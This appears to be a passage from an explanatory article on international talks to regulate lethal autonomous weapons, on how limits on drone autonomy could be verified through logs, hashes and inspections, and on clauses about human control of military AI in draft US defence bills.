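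1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand.
3. Later drafts replaced the protocol with an instrument that would combine binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
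5. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and the instrument could still be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

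Løvold emphasises that Russia and the United States can now veto any move towards binding rules. They could have done so under the original proposal too, because the CCW adopts protocols by consensus. Diplomats would also do much the same line-by-line drafting whether they called it "negotiating" or "elaborating" an instrument. The change of verb therefore matters less than the fact that no government has promised to aim for a treaty.

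States that want a treaty could take the work to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text. The Arms Trade Treaty was adopted this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus, but Russia never joined it and the United States never ratified it. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and India, which wants more discussion, both oppose splitting the work between forums. A treaty without the main producers could still set a standard and bind its members, but it would do little for the two armies at the river if either stayed out.

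### Why a limit on autonomy is hard to verify

Suppose a drone carries a camera, a small computer and a radio. When it finds a vehicle, it either sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval or attacks immediately, depending on its software. The drone looks the same in both cases, and the difference may be a single setting that an engineer can change on a thousand drones in an afternoon.

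Nuclear arms control has relied largely on counting large objects, such as missiles and their launchers. Counting drones would not show an inspector which of them need human approval before they attack.

Wreckage can provide some evidence of whether a human controlled a weapon. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Los Angeles Times that such weapons had no antenna for a human pilot but had a powerful onboard computer with pretrained target categories. According to Help Net Security, the computer used a commercial Nvidia chip with many civilian uses, so banning the chip would be impractical.

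This evidence suggests but does not prove that the software selected the final target. A drone without a radio antenna might have a pilot who steers it through a fibre-optic cable, or it might fly to coordinates that a person chose. Finding an antenna would have been even less informative, because a drone with a working radio link can still select its own target, and an army could fit a radio it never uses to hide a drone's autonomy.

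The September definition makes proof somewhat easier because it covers any system that is "capable" of attacking without an operator's intervention. An investigator would need to show what the software could do, not which mode was on during the attack. But the definition may also include drones whose operators approve every strike, in which case the rules for autonomous weapons would have to allow for supervised use.

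### Logs, inspections and rules on use

For each attack, an army could log when the software proposed the target, what the operator saw and when she approved the strike. The control station should store a copy, because the strike may destroy the drone. After a disputed attack, an investigator could check whether the approval came before the strike and how long the operator had to think. If jamming cut the link, the investigator could at least see the last instruction.

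The attacking army holds the log and could alter it. To make this harder, the army could give a neutral body a "hash" of each day's log that evening. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The body could later detect any change to the log without having seen the log beforehand. The hash would not show whether the log was false from the start.

An inspector could use the same method on the drone's software. The state would register the hash of an approved version, and the inspector would check the software on stored drones against it. The hash would not reveal how the software recognises targets. If 1 drone in 100 carried forbidden software, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. But the army could load the forbidden version after she left. Frequent updates would also require new hashes,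 and somebody would still have to establish what the registered version does.

Rules on use are easier to check from outside because some of the facts are visible. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons in towns, outsiders could establish that a strike had hit a town, but they would still have to show that the weapon had been autonomous. The treaty could require the attacker to produce evidence of human approval, and investigators would treat the strike as autonomous if the attacker had none. Armies would then have a reason to keep good logs, although a state could refuse to cooperate.

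Help Net Security says any agreement should authorise investigations after an incident. These would work best if investigators had both the wreckage, which the victims usually have, and the logs, which the attacker has. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz also thinks the current proposals do too little about accountability when human control is absent, according to the Asser Institute's summary of his argument in *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026).

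None of these measures would reliably reveal a secret stock of autonomous drones before a war, but they could expose repeated violations during one and help a government check its own forces. They are therefore good enough for a ban that requires honest states to give up little, but probably not for one that would leave an army helpless if its enemy cheated.

### The American defence bill

A statute would not restrain America's rivals, but Congress can demand Pentagon records that no foreign inspector could get. It has already closed part of a gap in Directive 3000.09. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon, but the law does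 not require the Pentagon to tell the public. The duty to notify Congress also applies to any directive that replaces the current one.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI but sets conditions on them. The table compares the draft's main clauses with current policy.

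| Clause in the Senate committee's draft | Current policy | What the clause would add |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | In the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite | Only Congress could remove the standard |
| Supervision by operators, with adequate monitoring data | Trained operators must be able to see the weapon's status | An explicit duty to make supervision possible |
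| Methods to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes for manual control | Operators must be able to switch functions on and off | Manual control as a backup |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | A general principle that AI should be traceable | Specific evidence for investigators |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Not part of the directive | A way for programmes to learn from one another |
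| Review of autonomous weapons | Senior review under the directive | A basis in statute |
| No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | A 2024 law states a policy of human action | A categorical prohibition |

The meaning of the clauses on supervision and termination could change the most depending on how the Pentagon interprets them. A drone that attacks after losing its radio link would violate them if an operator must be able to stop the weapon throughout its flight, but it could comply if the design only has to include a stop function that works while the radio link is active. Congress could settle this in one sentence by specifying what a weapon must do when it loses contact.

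The records clause would help after an attack like the one in Minab, if it also covered the software that proposes targets to people. But the "logic" of software that learned from examples is difficult to record. Engineers can save the image, the software version, the target category and the confidence score, which would show what the system did but not fully explain why.

The committee would also have the Pentagon's independent test office check that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. This testing would be useful if the office could do it, but the office has lost about half its staff.

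The committee's text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority included it in the draft from the start, so the basic requirements have some support in both parties. Some Democrats wanted the rules to go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, and other Democratic senators had proposed more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee adopted.

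The House of Representatives passed a looser version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. It would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would cover more kinds of AI than the Senate's weapons clauses, and would include problems that arise in testing and procurement. But reporting only helps people learn from failures that a required stop function might prevent.

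The Senate had voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to open debate on its version, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's cost, so the vote does not measure support for the AI clauses. Congress had apparently still not settled the final text in early December, when Defense Daily described the bill's support for the new Autonomous Warfare Command as doubtful. None of these clauses can become law until both chambers approve the same text and send it to the president.
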